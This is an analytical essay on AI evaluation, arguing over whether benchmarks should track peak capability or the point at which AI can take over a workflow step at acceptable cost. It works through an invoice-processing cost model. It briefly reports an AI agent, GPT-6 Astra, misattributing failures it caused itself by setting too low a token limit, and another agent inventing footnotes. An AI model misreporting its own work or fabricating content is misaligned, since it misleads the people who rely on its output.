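# Measuring Workflow Substitutability Rather Than Peak Capability in AI Evaluations

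## What a benchmark score shows and what replacing a step requires

AI evaluation tests what AI systems can do, often using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. The tasks might include answering exam questions, repairing software faults or drafting documents. Developers quote the scores, and buyers increasingly use them to decide which model to deploy. Most scores measure peak capability, the best performance a system reaches with good supporting software, generous resources and often several attempts.

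A firm, hospital or public office that is considering handing work to an AI system needs to know whether the system can take over a particular part of its work at acceptable quality, reliability and total cost. The extent to which AI can do this is called workflow substitutability. Whether evaluations should track it rather than peak capability depends first on what each involves.

### How a score comes about

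To make a benchmark, someone writes or collects a set of tasks. An evaluator then chooses a prompt, which is the text that presents the task to the model, and often a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. A model that works through a task over many actions, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter, is called an agent. The evaluator runs the model once or several times on each task and grades the results with an answer key, a test suite, a human expert or a second model. The score is the average of these grades.

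These choices can change a score considerably. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, the scaffold matters most among the choices in setting up a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran one model, with one scaffold and one set of coding tasks, under six limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limit than under the strictest. Some of the extra resources only prevented crashes, but above about three times the recommended amount, the agent began to solve problems it had failed before, because it could install large packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory.

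One model has many possible scores, and evaluators have reasons to look for a high one. A clumsy prompt hides abilities the model has. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance agreed among nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to experiment with prompts and settings before they report a result, using data kept apart from the final test. It adds that they need not aim for the upper bound, since an average suits typical performance and a worst-case figure suits risk. Ordinary scoring rules also don't deduct points for longer reasoning, a bigger machine or another attempt. The score also depends on how the evaluator combines attempts, because pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) can be far higher than pass^k (the chance that all k succeed).

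A high benchmark score is decent evidence that a system can do tasks like those in the benchmark when someone sets it up well. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, since a better scaffold might have helped.

### Task, step, workflow, job

For example, when a supplier invoice arrives, someone records its details, compares it with the purchase order and the record of goods received (a three-way match), looks for duplicates, gets any further approval, and pays it. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a software design with separate agents for capturing the invoice, validating it, detecting duplicates, proposing the payment and executing it.

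A workflow is the whole ordered sequence of steps, including its checks and handovers. A step, such as validation, is a part of the workflow that the organisation can assign to a person or a machine and check separately. A job is the set of steps assigned to one employee, perhaps from several workflows. For example, the clerk who validates invoices may also chase suppliers and help close the monthly accounts. "Task", the loosest of these terms, means a piece of work described by itself, as in a benchmark or in an occupational database such as the US Department of Labor's O*NET, which lists occupations and what each involves.

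A benchmark task and a workflow step can look identical on paper but differ in practice. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) included an invoice-matching task in *AGIBenchmark* and graded it on the final state of the simulated records, regardless of how convincing the agent's closing message was. Ten of fifteen small, freely downloadable models passed. When a correction to a receipt arrived partway through, six of those ten failed. Each model had one run per condition, so luck explains some of the change, though no model that failed the original version passed the one with the correction.

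The same benchmark has twelve tasks in which the agent must change a record, such as a booking or a ledger entry. In one condition, the first attempt returned an inconclusive status, and the agent had to find out whether the change had gone through. The two best models each completed 11 of the 12 tasks when replies were clear. When replies were inconclusive, one completed 11 of 24 runs and the other 12 of 24. These are small models, and stronger ones may do better. But late corrections and unclear confirmations are ordinary in an accounts department, so a test without them leaves out part of the step.

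Rules also change. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent receives an invoice for $45,000, finds a purchase order for the same amount and an approved supplier, and records the three-way match as satisfied. However, the agent is following an outdated written procedure. Current policy requires every invoice above $25,000 to go to the procurement department. The supplier's record has a flag to that effect, but the procedure doesn't include checking it. The agent succeeds at the matching task but makes an error in the company's workflow, which a reviewer using the same procedure would also miss.

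### Replacement and assistance

An AI replaces a person at a step if it does the step instead of them, and assists if the person still does the step with its help. A clerk who reads an AI's list of possible discrepancies and then decides on each invoice is being assisted. If the AI decides and a supervisor checks its decisions, the AI has replaced the clerk at that step, although the workflow still includes a person, whose checking is a new step.

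The vocabulary varies between authors. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) calls a step "augmented" when the AI executes it and a worker then verifies the output, and "automated" only when nobody looks at it. Both count as replacement under the definitions used here, the first with a check and the second without.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on benchmarks, points out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but inadequate on its own. A person who is already doing the step can discard a bad suggestion. Without that person, someone has to find the 10% of results that are wrong, or the organisation has to accept the errors.

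### The replacement condition

These considerations fit into one sum. The AI's cost per case is

a + v + f·r + m·L + F/N

Here a is the cost of running the AI on one case, and v is the cost of checking its output. The check catches errors in a share f of cases, and a person redoes each of those at a cost of r. It misses errors in a share m of cases, and each missed error costs the organisation L. The set-up cost F (connecting the system to the company's records, writing instructions and testing) is spread over the N cases the system will handle before it needs replacing or rebuilding.

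Replacement saves money when this total is below the human's cost per case, including the cost of the human's own errors. The share of missed errors must also stay under the organisation's limit.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) use a similar sum in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker who delegates to AI incurs the costs of running it, verifying its output and redoing work where verification detects errors, plus a separate loss for failures. They leave out set-up costs, which is reasonable for a single worker using a ready-made tool. But for a company that has to connect software to its ledger, those costs can determine whether replacing the step is worthwhile.

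For example, suppose a clerk costs $6 per invoice and makes errors on 1% of them. Each error costs $100, so the total human cost is $7 per invoice. The AI costs $0.30 per invoice and makes errors on 11% of them. Checking each invoice costs $1.50 and catches the errors on 10% of invoices, leaving 1% with uncaught errors. A person redoes the caught cases at $6 each. Set-up costs $20,000, and the system will handle 10,000 invoices.

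| Arrangement | Doing the step | Check | Redone cases | Missed errors | Set-up | Total per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $6.00 | – | – | $1.00 | – | $7.00 |
| AI with check | $0.30 | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $5.40 |
| AI without check | $0.30 | – | – | $11.00 | $2.00 | $13.30 |
| AI with check, 2,000 invoices | $0.30 | $1.50 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $13.40 |
| Stronger model with check | $3.00 | $1.50 | $0.30 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $7.80 |

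Replacing the clerk with the AI saves money, at $5.40 against $7, even though the AI makes eleven times as many errors. The saving depends on the check, because without it every error goes through and the total rises to $13.30. The saving also disappears if the check costs more than $3.10, about half the cost of having the clerk do the work.

Volume matters as much. At 2,000 invoices instead of 10,000, the same system with the same accuracy costs $13.40 per invoice. It breaks even at about 5,560 invoices. The same benchmark result could therefore justify adopting the system at a large company and rejecting it at a small one.

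The stronger model in the last row of the table would score higher on a benchmark than the weaker one, 94% to 89%, but it costs more to use overall. It errs on 6% of invoices instead of 11%, and the check catches five of every six of its errors. Because the check was already catching the errors that the stronger model avoids, the improvement saves only the redoing of five invoices in a hundred, which is worth $0.30 per invoice. The stronger model costs $2.70 more per invoice to run. Its total cost of $7.80 per invoice is therefore higher than that of either the weaker model or the clerk. It would cost less than the clerk if its price fell below $2.20 a run, and less than the weaker model only if its price fell below $0.60.

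The numbers are made up, and the ranking depends on them. If an error cost $10 instead of $100, the cheapest arrangement would be the weak model with no check. The calculation also slightly understates the cost of using the AI, because it ignores good invoices that the checker sends back by mistake and the clerk's 1% error rate on the redone cases (which would add 10 cents).

### What the score leaves out

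An ordinary accuracy figure supplies only one part of the cost calculation, f + m. The 89% in the example means that 11% of cases contain errors. It doesn't measure how many of those errors a check will catch, and most of the cost depends on that. If another model also scores 89% but its mistakes look more plausible, so that the check catches only 5 of the 11 percentage points, its total is $10.10.

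Some benchmarks try to give dangerous errors more weight. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a test that involves screening 60 supplier invoices for problems that a human should review. It gives separate credit for the share of faulty invoices flagged, on the grounds that a missed fault is the costly kind of error here. This score makes up 30% of a weighted mean, alongside overall flagging accuracy (30%), naming the right type of fault (20%) and the quality of the stated reason (20%). A ten-point drop in the share of faulty invoices flagged directly lowers the mean by three points, and a fifteen-point gain in the quality of the reasons offsets that loss, a trade no accounts department would accept.

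The condition therefore has a ceiling as well as a total. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) reach a similar position in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises*, after a trial of ten agent platforms at a global bank. They propose pass-or-fail gates on matters such as authorisation and minimum reliability, which a platform must clear before anyone looks at its capability scores. Their calculation of a deployment's net value subtracts the cost of oversight and the expected loss from wrong actions, and they argue that a buyer can get the terms of this calculation from a pilot but not from a vendor's demonstration. This is also true of most of the terms above. L, N and r are facts about the organisation and would be the same whichever model it bought.

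An organisation can also stay within an error limit by handing over only some of the cases. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, give a statistical procedure for doing this. One AI component proposes answers, another scores them, and human experts judge a sample of those that pass. The procedure uses these judgments to set the score an answer needs to go out without human review and the number of attempts the AI may make. Among the settings that keep released errors under the limit with a chosen level of confidence, it picks the one expected to release the most answers. In a test on questions about financial reports, with a limit of 5%, it released about 24% of answers and left the rest to people. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

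A result like that is safe but may not save money. If the invoice system could release only 24% of 10,000 invoices, its $20,000 set-up cost would come to more than $8 for each of the 2,400 released, compared with $7 for the clerk. The experts' time judging the sample would add to that cost.

The person who decides whether to check may not bear the loss from missed errors. In the invoice example, dropping the check saves $2.10 of human effort per invoice but adds $10 in losses. If the supervisor does the checking and the company bears the loss, the supervisor has a reason to stop checking. Huang and colleagues show that fully rational workers can over-delegate in this way, and that a small difference in how well they spot errors can determine whether they check carefully or not at all.

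Whether AI can replace a step also depends on the steps around it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three consecutive steps, two of which take less worker time when a person does them than when AI does, if each step is considered alone. Assigning each step to whichever option takes less worker time uses 35.4 units in total. Letting AI run all three, with one check at the end and a fresh attempt after each failure, uses only 15.6, even though AI gets the middle step right just 30% of the time, because one check replaces three separate pieces of human work. So a step that fails the replacement condition by itself can pass it as part of a longer run, and testing steps one at a time can understate what AI could take over.

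### Three views of what to measure

People disagree about whether AI evaluations should keep reporting mainly the best a system can do, or track when it becomes cheap and reliable enough to take over a step of real work. Some would keep the focus on best performance, because it shows what has become possible before anyone has made it cheap or routine. Others would focus on replacement, because costs, checks and missed errors determine what organisations hand over to AI. A third group would measure workers and AI together, because a person still does the step in much of the work that involves AI.

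## The case for tracking the best performance a system can reach

People who build benchmarks argue that somebody has to find out what AI can do at its best, and that a firm's private trial won't. Peak results show what AI may soon do cheaply. Testing for them also reduces the risk of blaming a model for a clumsy set-up and allows comparison across models and years. The resulting rankings often match those from other tests. Few benchmark builders, however, believe that a top score means a system is ready to do a job.

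### Expensive results as early notice

In 2012 an eight-layer neural network easily beat other methods at classifying the photographs in ImageNet, a large benchmark. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) credits that result with starting the deep learning revolution. An employer watching only for software that could already replace a worker would probably have missed this advance.

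Problems that an AI system can solve only at great expense tend to become cheaper to solve. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year for the leading models. At that pace, a run that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and collects data on AI, similarly argues in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that cheaper computing or further training may soon bring within reach abilities that now take an impractical amount of computing. Safety researchers also want this kind of advance warning about dangerous abilities.

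Peak scores don't show when economic effects will arrive, though. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers can't be found with a web search. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch, said in an Epoch AI podcast that in 2020 he would have expected a system that could solve such questions to affect the economy far more than AI had when it scored about 50%. His colleague Greg Burnham replied that the scores had correctly indicated the direction, since investment and revenue followed, and that people had misjudged the timing. That is a fair defence of benchmarks as a warning, but an employer planning a budget also needs to know when the effects will come.

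### Drawing out a system's best

A failed test may be the tester's fault. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter platform. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the text properly, and on its second try it started reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, another browser agent, copied the main text on its second try but made up the footnotes. If Ho had stopped after the first agent, he would have concluded that AI couldn't copy and paste an article.

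Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each of three tasks because he wanted to reflect how he uses AI in practice, and he admitted that he could have done much more to improve the results. That is a sensible amount of effort for someone deciding what to hand over to AI next week, but too little to establish what AI can't do.

MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch and the evaluation group METR, allows far more. An agent receives a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to reproduce the program's behaviour exactly. Adamczewski said on the Epoch AI podcast that the best systems rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which he guessed would take an unaided engineer several weeks. They didn't finish programs of around 100,000 lines, even with up to a billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a run. His best guess was that more tokens would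 be enough to finish them. He had designed the benchmark to be very hard, but models were solving many of its tasks before its release.

Nobody knows how much computing to use when testing for a system's best performance. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to show logarithmic gains at best, so each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing that the last one did. It also isn't clear whether to use that computing for longer reasoning, several agents or a specialised scaffold. A "peak" result is therefore the best that anyone has found so far, and it may depend on a budget that no business would approve.

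### One scale for many models and years

If two companies each try an AI system on their own invoices, their results aren't comparable, because their records, rules and error costs differ. A company may not be able to compare its own results from one year to the next if its procedures have changed. A public benchmark keeps the tasks fixed, which makes results easier to compare.

Individual benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, so Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each benchmark, a statistical model fits an S-shaped curve relating a system's index score to its expected benchmark score. Easy benchmarks distinguish among weaker systems and hard ones among stronger systems, so the index can compare models released years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index to find that the best score rose about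 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Private trials could hardly have revealed this change. But the index has no natural unit, so the 90% figure depends partly on how the statistical model spaces the scale.

The index works because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, and Epoch AI offers two possible explanations. The scores may reflect a general ability, in which case progress on public tests should carry over to untested work. Or developers may be buying training data for one field after another, in which case performance outside those fields could lag well behind. Epoch does not settle on either explanation, but it reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, which is some evidence for general ability.

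Comparability matters most to people who can't run their own trial. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before it commits. A regulator often can't run one and needs public, standardised evidence before a system is in use.

### Rankings that outlast the scores

The best evidence that benchmark rankings hold up on new images comes from image recognition. For years researchers tested their models on the same public images in ImageNet and in CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures, so they could have been tuning their models to those images without getting better at recognising others. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by repeating the original collection process to make new test sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and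 by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models barely changed.

Each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each point on the old CIFAR-10 test to about 1.7. If the improvements had come from tuning to the old images, they should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

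Language models give weaker support for tracking the best performance. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt explains that language models learn from huge collections of internet text, and some have seen more material resembling the test than others. A worse model can therefore score higher because it is better prepared. Adding a few weak models to a leaderboard that combines many tasks can also change the order at the top, a problem familiar from voting systems.

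*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on tests of common sense with their rankings on other tasks people might use them for. A model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two, and the top three had little overlap. The models tested include small ones from 2022 to 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest current systems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two mathematics benchmarks ranked models differently at first, but much more similarly once every model had practised on the task before the test. This suggests that the models have an underlying order, though buyers usually see the uncorrected rankings.

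Even a sound overall ranking can mislead a buyer who needs a model for one purpose. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering.

This evidence fits Koyejo's distinction between a compass and a certificate. A benchmark can show which direction is better without certifying that a system is good enough for a given use. Testing the replacement condition requires a certificate, because the condition compares the AI's errors and costs with a person's. A ranking helps a company choose which models to try, but it can't show that any of them would do the step for less than the clerk.

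### What an employer can learn from Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored about 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. The two scores aren't strictly comparable. Tools can raise a score, and the early one was low partly by design, since Phan and colleagues rejected questions that the models of the day could answer.

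Even so, the rise is very large. An employer who tried AI on specialist questions in early 2025 and gave up should try again, because their conclusion is out of date. A small firm without a chemist or tax historian can reasonably expect useful answers to many self-contained questions in those fields.

An employer can't infer from a model's score on *Humanity's Last Exam* that it would do a specialist's job, because the exam supplies the questions and at work someone often has to find out what the question is. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found that models had passed every human level on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but added that this arguably reflects breadth of recall more than an ability to do science.

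Results from the same month show how much peak capability and performance on real work can differ. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models met 65% of the marking criteria on average. GPT-6 Astra, running a pilot experiment, set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models, and more knowledge of chemistry wouldn't have prevented either mistake.

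### Leaked answers, ceilings and easy grading

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Defenders of benchmarks often reply that contamination barely changes how models rank. Zhu (2026) found this in *The Price of Intelligence*, which uses benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for quality. When Zhu left out benchmarks with signs of contamination, the new ranking agreed with the original at 0.998, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, equal to two-thirds of the estimated fall of 0.73. Contamination is therefore still a problem for anyone who needs the level of performance and not just the ranking. One remedy is to use problems whose answers don't exist yet, as Epoch does in a benchmark of unsolved mathematics.

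Training to the test is harder to police, because practising a type of question isn't cheating. Giving every model the same practice corrects the comparison, at extra cost, but doesn't show whether the skill extends beyond that type of question.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Nearly half of widely used benchmarks are saturated, according to research that Koyejo cites. Burnham, in the Epoch AI podcast, considers this an acceptable drawback. GPQA, which experts wrote and cross-checked in 2023, lasted about two years. A saturated test still shows that a whole class of tasks is now within reach. New tests cost more as models improve, sometimes millions of dollars, but Adamczewski responds that the information they provide also becomes more valuable.

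The most damaging objection is about which tasks benchmarks include. In *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, Reiter complains that developers chase scores in mathematics and science, which few users need, and overlook qualities that are hard to grade. Reiter works on AI for patients and has repeatedly seen models produce upsetting text. Because no benchmark measures emotional tact, people treat it as less important, and so nobody funds one.

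Evaluators can answer part of this by paying people to grade. Burnham's favourite example is the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official judges marked Google's anonymous solutions by the same process as the students'. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, choose their subjects by value instead, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law. They leave out government and real estate, arguing that a test of the strongest models should focus on work where those models matter most. This is a reasonable way to track the strongest models, but a public office would learn little from it about its own work.

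### Why high scores have not brought matching economic effects

Ho's example of the mismatch is GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch's essay *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts* attributes part of the mismatch to low expectations. In 2016, language model researchers hardly thought of the models as doing useful work, so they designed cheap, simple stand-ins for real tasks, and models then improved faster than those designs allowed for. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark makers often set difficulty by what earlier models could do, without reference to human performance.

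On this account, particular benchmarks are at fault, and better ones should track usefulness more closely. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect GDPval and two similar tests to do so, though they warn that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation. Burnham says on the Epoch AI podcast that Brand compares the tasks to fixing bugs. Systems that became good at fixing bugs changed how programmers spend their day without replacing the profession.

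A bolder defence is that real work lowers performance by a roughly constant factor. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) calls this a "messiness tax" on the length of task a model can handle. Suppose this length doubles every six months on benchmarks, and messy work cuts it to an eighth. Performance on real work then trails benchmark performance by three doublings, or 18 months, and the benchmark trend still forecasts it well if the delay is included.

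The newest evidence counts against this defence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projected task lengths with figures from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times too long. A constant factor of 33 would mean a delay of about two and a half years, but Naam also finds that the gap is growing, and if so, the delay is growing too. The projections are extrapolations from Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation rather than the messiness of real work.

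## The case for tracking when a step can be handed over

If performance on real work trails benchmark scores by a varying amount, an evaluator could directly measure when an organisation can hand a step over to an AI system. The case for doing this is that much of AI's value, and much of the disruption it causes, arrives when a system becomes good enough to take over a step. Until then, even a fast-rising score changes little about who does the work.

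### Why the savings come late

Suppose an AI system drafts a contract and gets 90% of the clauses right. A test with partial credit would score it 90%, but the lawyer still has to read every clause, and if an early mistake affects the rest, she may have to start again. When Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own work, earning partial credit was also much easier than producing work the office would accept.

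In the invoice example, steady gains in accuracy change the clerk's work abruptly. If the check catches ten of every eleven errors, a company with 10,000 invoices breaks even when the AI is 78% accurate. A new model that raises accuracy from 50% to 75% cuts the cost per invoice from $11.07 to $7.44, but the clerk costs $7, so the company changes nothing. Another three or four points make the AI cheaper, and the company hands over the step. Above about 98%, so few errors remain that the check costs more than it saves, and the company could drop that too.

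Redone work has an even larger effect when AI carries out several steps in a row. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the expected cost of such a run is the cost of the final, checked step divided by the product of all the steps' success rates. If three steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed 73% of the time, which multiplies the cost by 1.4. If each succeeds only 50% of the time, the cost is multiplied by eight. Progress on one step can therefore make AI worth using for neighbouring steps.

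Cheaper models don't guarantee that a step can be handed over. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two hurdles: AI must produce the output cheaply, and a person must be able to verify it affordably. More computing power lowers the cost of production, but the cost of verification depends on experienced people's time. Verification is especially expensive when mistakes take a long time to show. Its cost can rise even as checking gets faster, if experts' wages grow more quickly than their checking speed.

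The threshold argument is strongest for a single step in a single organisation. Thousands of companies with different wages and volumes would cross their thresholds at different times, so the change across an economy could look gradual. The argument is also weaker where errors are easy to spot, because a person can use the good parts of a flawed result.

### Capability, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain the delay between scores and effects in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods, such as a better language model, from the applications developers build with them and people's adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own speed. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital has to find out whether a product built on it is safe and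 then change its routines.

One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant someone already suspected an infection. Adoption can take far longer than fixing a fault like this. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned their buildings and working methods around it.

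In his World Bank talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches a measure to each stage of AI development and adoption. Benchmarks suit models, while uplift studies, which compare professionals' work with and without AI, suit products. Surveys can track early adoption, and economic statistics can track the reorganisation that follows. A test of whether AI can take over a step belongs at the product stage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to measure an application's usefulness is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions, where it either replaces or assists their labour.

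Handing over a step may still not speed up the workflow. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report repeatedly finding that AI tackles parts of workflows that aren't the bottleneck, because earlier technology has already sped those parts up. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of software engineering to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, and testing, integrating and answering for the result. On that estimate, even instant coding would remove only about a third of the work.

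Their position has not changed after a year and a half of rapid progress in models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. This is a good argument for testing applications as well as models, but a weaker one for making replacement the main measure, because Narayanan expects agents that collaborate with people to succeed more often, for now, than agents that automate people's work.

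In *The last mile problem in AI*, published by Brookings, Neil Thompson's group at MIT distinguishes work that AI can technically do from work that is worth giving to it. Checking food quality makes up about 6% of a baker's work. In a bakery with five bakers, each costing $48,000 a year, a camera system that took over these checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more bakers. The group calls the size at which the savings equal the system's cost the minimum viable scale. It estimates that only 23% of workers' pay for visual tasks goes to work that AI could do adequately and more cheaply.

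### What a report on one step would contain

A substitutability report would begin by stating what a finished case must contain, who judges it, and what share of missed errors the organisation will tolerate. The evaluator should fix this acceptance standard before seeing any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the system achieved is good enough.

The report would then give the success rate over repeated runs of the same cases. Narayanan points out that 70% accuracy can mean that an agent always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, or that it has a 30% chance of failing on any task. Over four runs, the first agent gets 70% of tasks right every time, and the second only 24%. A company could hand the first agent the tasks it always gets right, but it couldn't tell in advance which of the second agent's results to trust. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined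 distinguishes the two. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* puts the accuracy needed for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999%.

Next, the report would include the full cost of each accepted result. To estimate it, the evaluator needs to know how many errors the reviewers catch, and can measure this by planting errors in a sample of outputs. The report would also include the volume needed to recover the set-up cost, about 5,560 invoices in the earlier example. Finally, it would include the date and the exact version of everything tested, including the instructions to the reviewers.

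### EnterpriseVal and the credit memos

*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) proposes an evaluation with most of these parts and describes a pilot at a global bank. The evaluation covers a fixed combination of model, prompts, document search, tools, safeguards and human reviewers. If the bank changes the review procedure, it has a different system and must evaluate it again.

EnterpriseVal bases the level of testing on how independently the system acts, scored from 0 to 4, and how serious its errors would be, scored from 1 to 4. It averages the two scores and rounds up. Drafting credit memos, which help a bank decide whether to lend, scores 1 and 3, so it needs level 2 testing. At that level, evaluators must measure agreement between graders, report confidence intervals and run each task at least twice. Level 3 requires at least four runs and limits the cost per successful task.

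Before anyone sees the results, the business owner, the model owner and the bank's risk staff agree on a minimum and a target for each measure. A system that misses any minimum is rated "reject", so good citations can't make up for invented facts. A system that reaches every target is rated "scale", which allows wider use without extra controls. A system that meets every minimum but misses a target is rated "conditional". The bank may use it with more review or a narrower scope, and commits to a date for reaching the targets. The decision uses the pessimistic end of each confidence interval.

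EnterpriseVal also estimates annual value, reducing the savings by the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss. The printed formula deducts review time twice, once from the hours saved and once as a separate cost, so it understates the system's value.

In the credit pilot, analysts uploaded company filings, broker research and internal figures, and the AI drafted one of a memo's 13 sections, with citations. An automatic step checked the draft against credit policy, and the analyst edited it. Human graders scored drafts written by two models.

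| Measure | Minimum | Target | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with unsupported claims (hallucination rate) | under 10% | under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Key elements captured | over 50% | over 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Cited passages that the text used | over 65% | over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Policy problems found by the automatic check | over 75% | over 80% | 80% | 95% |

These are encouraging results on real lending documents. The hallucination rate is also a strict measure, because it counts a true statement as unsupported if it comes from outside the permitted sources. But some of the thresholds are very low. A memo could omit almost half of what an expert expects and still meet the target for key elements. At a hallucination rate of 1.6%, a section of 60 sentences would contain about one unsupported claim, so the analyst would still have to check every sentence. The bank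 didn't time the analysts, so nobody knows whether checking took less time than writing.

In a second workflow, the AI rewrote ten of the bank's written procedures in a standard format. The procedures' owners estimated that doing this by hand would take an average of 27.4 hours per document. After an improved version of the AI pipeline rewrote them, the owners estimated that each of the seven documents assessed still needed 2.9 hours of work. Nobody graded the new versions for faithfulness to the originals, and a rewrite that dropped a legal requirement could cost the bank more than it saved.

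Ali and colleagues acknowledge the pilot's limits. The bank kept no record of sample sizes, confidence intervals or agreement between graders, and the graders didn't always work blind. The pilot didn't show how reliable the systems were over repeated runs or whether they brought the bank any financial benefit, and Ali and colleagues haven't yet measured how many errors reviewers catch. Under EnterpriseVal's own rules, these results can't justify a decision to scale. They do show that a large regulated institution can write down its standards and grade AI against them. Setting the standards was useful even where grading wasn't finished. In a third workflow, it revealed that the design had asked the model to grade its own hallucinations.

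### Different thresholds, private data and selective reporting

EnterpriseVal's thresholds are specific to the firm by design, which invites the objection that a hospital can learn nothing from a bank's threshold, and another bank may learn very little. Ali and colleagues suspect that similar institutions would choose similar thresholds, and propose asking several to set them independently for the same artificial tasks.

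A better reply is to publish a curve instead of a single verdict. For the invoice example, it would look like this:

| Invoices the system will handle | Accuracy at which AI saves money | Accuracy if it must also let through no more errors than the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 67% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 78% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 92% |
| 2,000 | none | none |

A company could find its invoice volume in the table and compare the accuracy it needs with what current models achieve. The table also shows how far a system falls short, which a verdict of "not yet" would not show. At 2,000 invoices, even a perfect system would lose money, so the company should wait for cheaper set-up.

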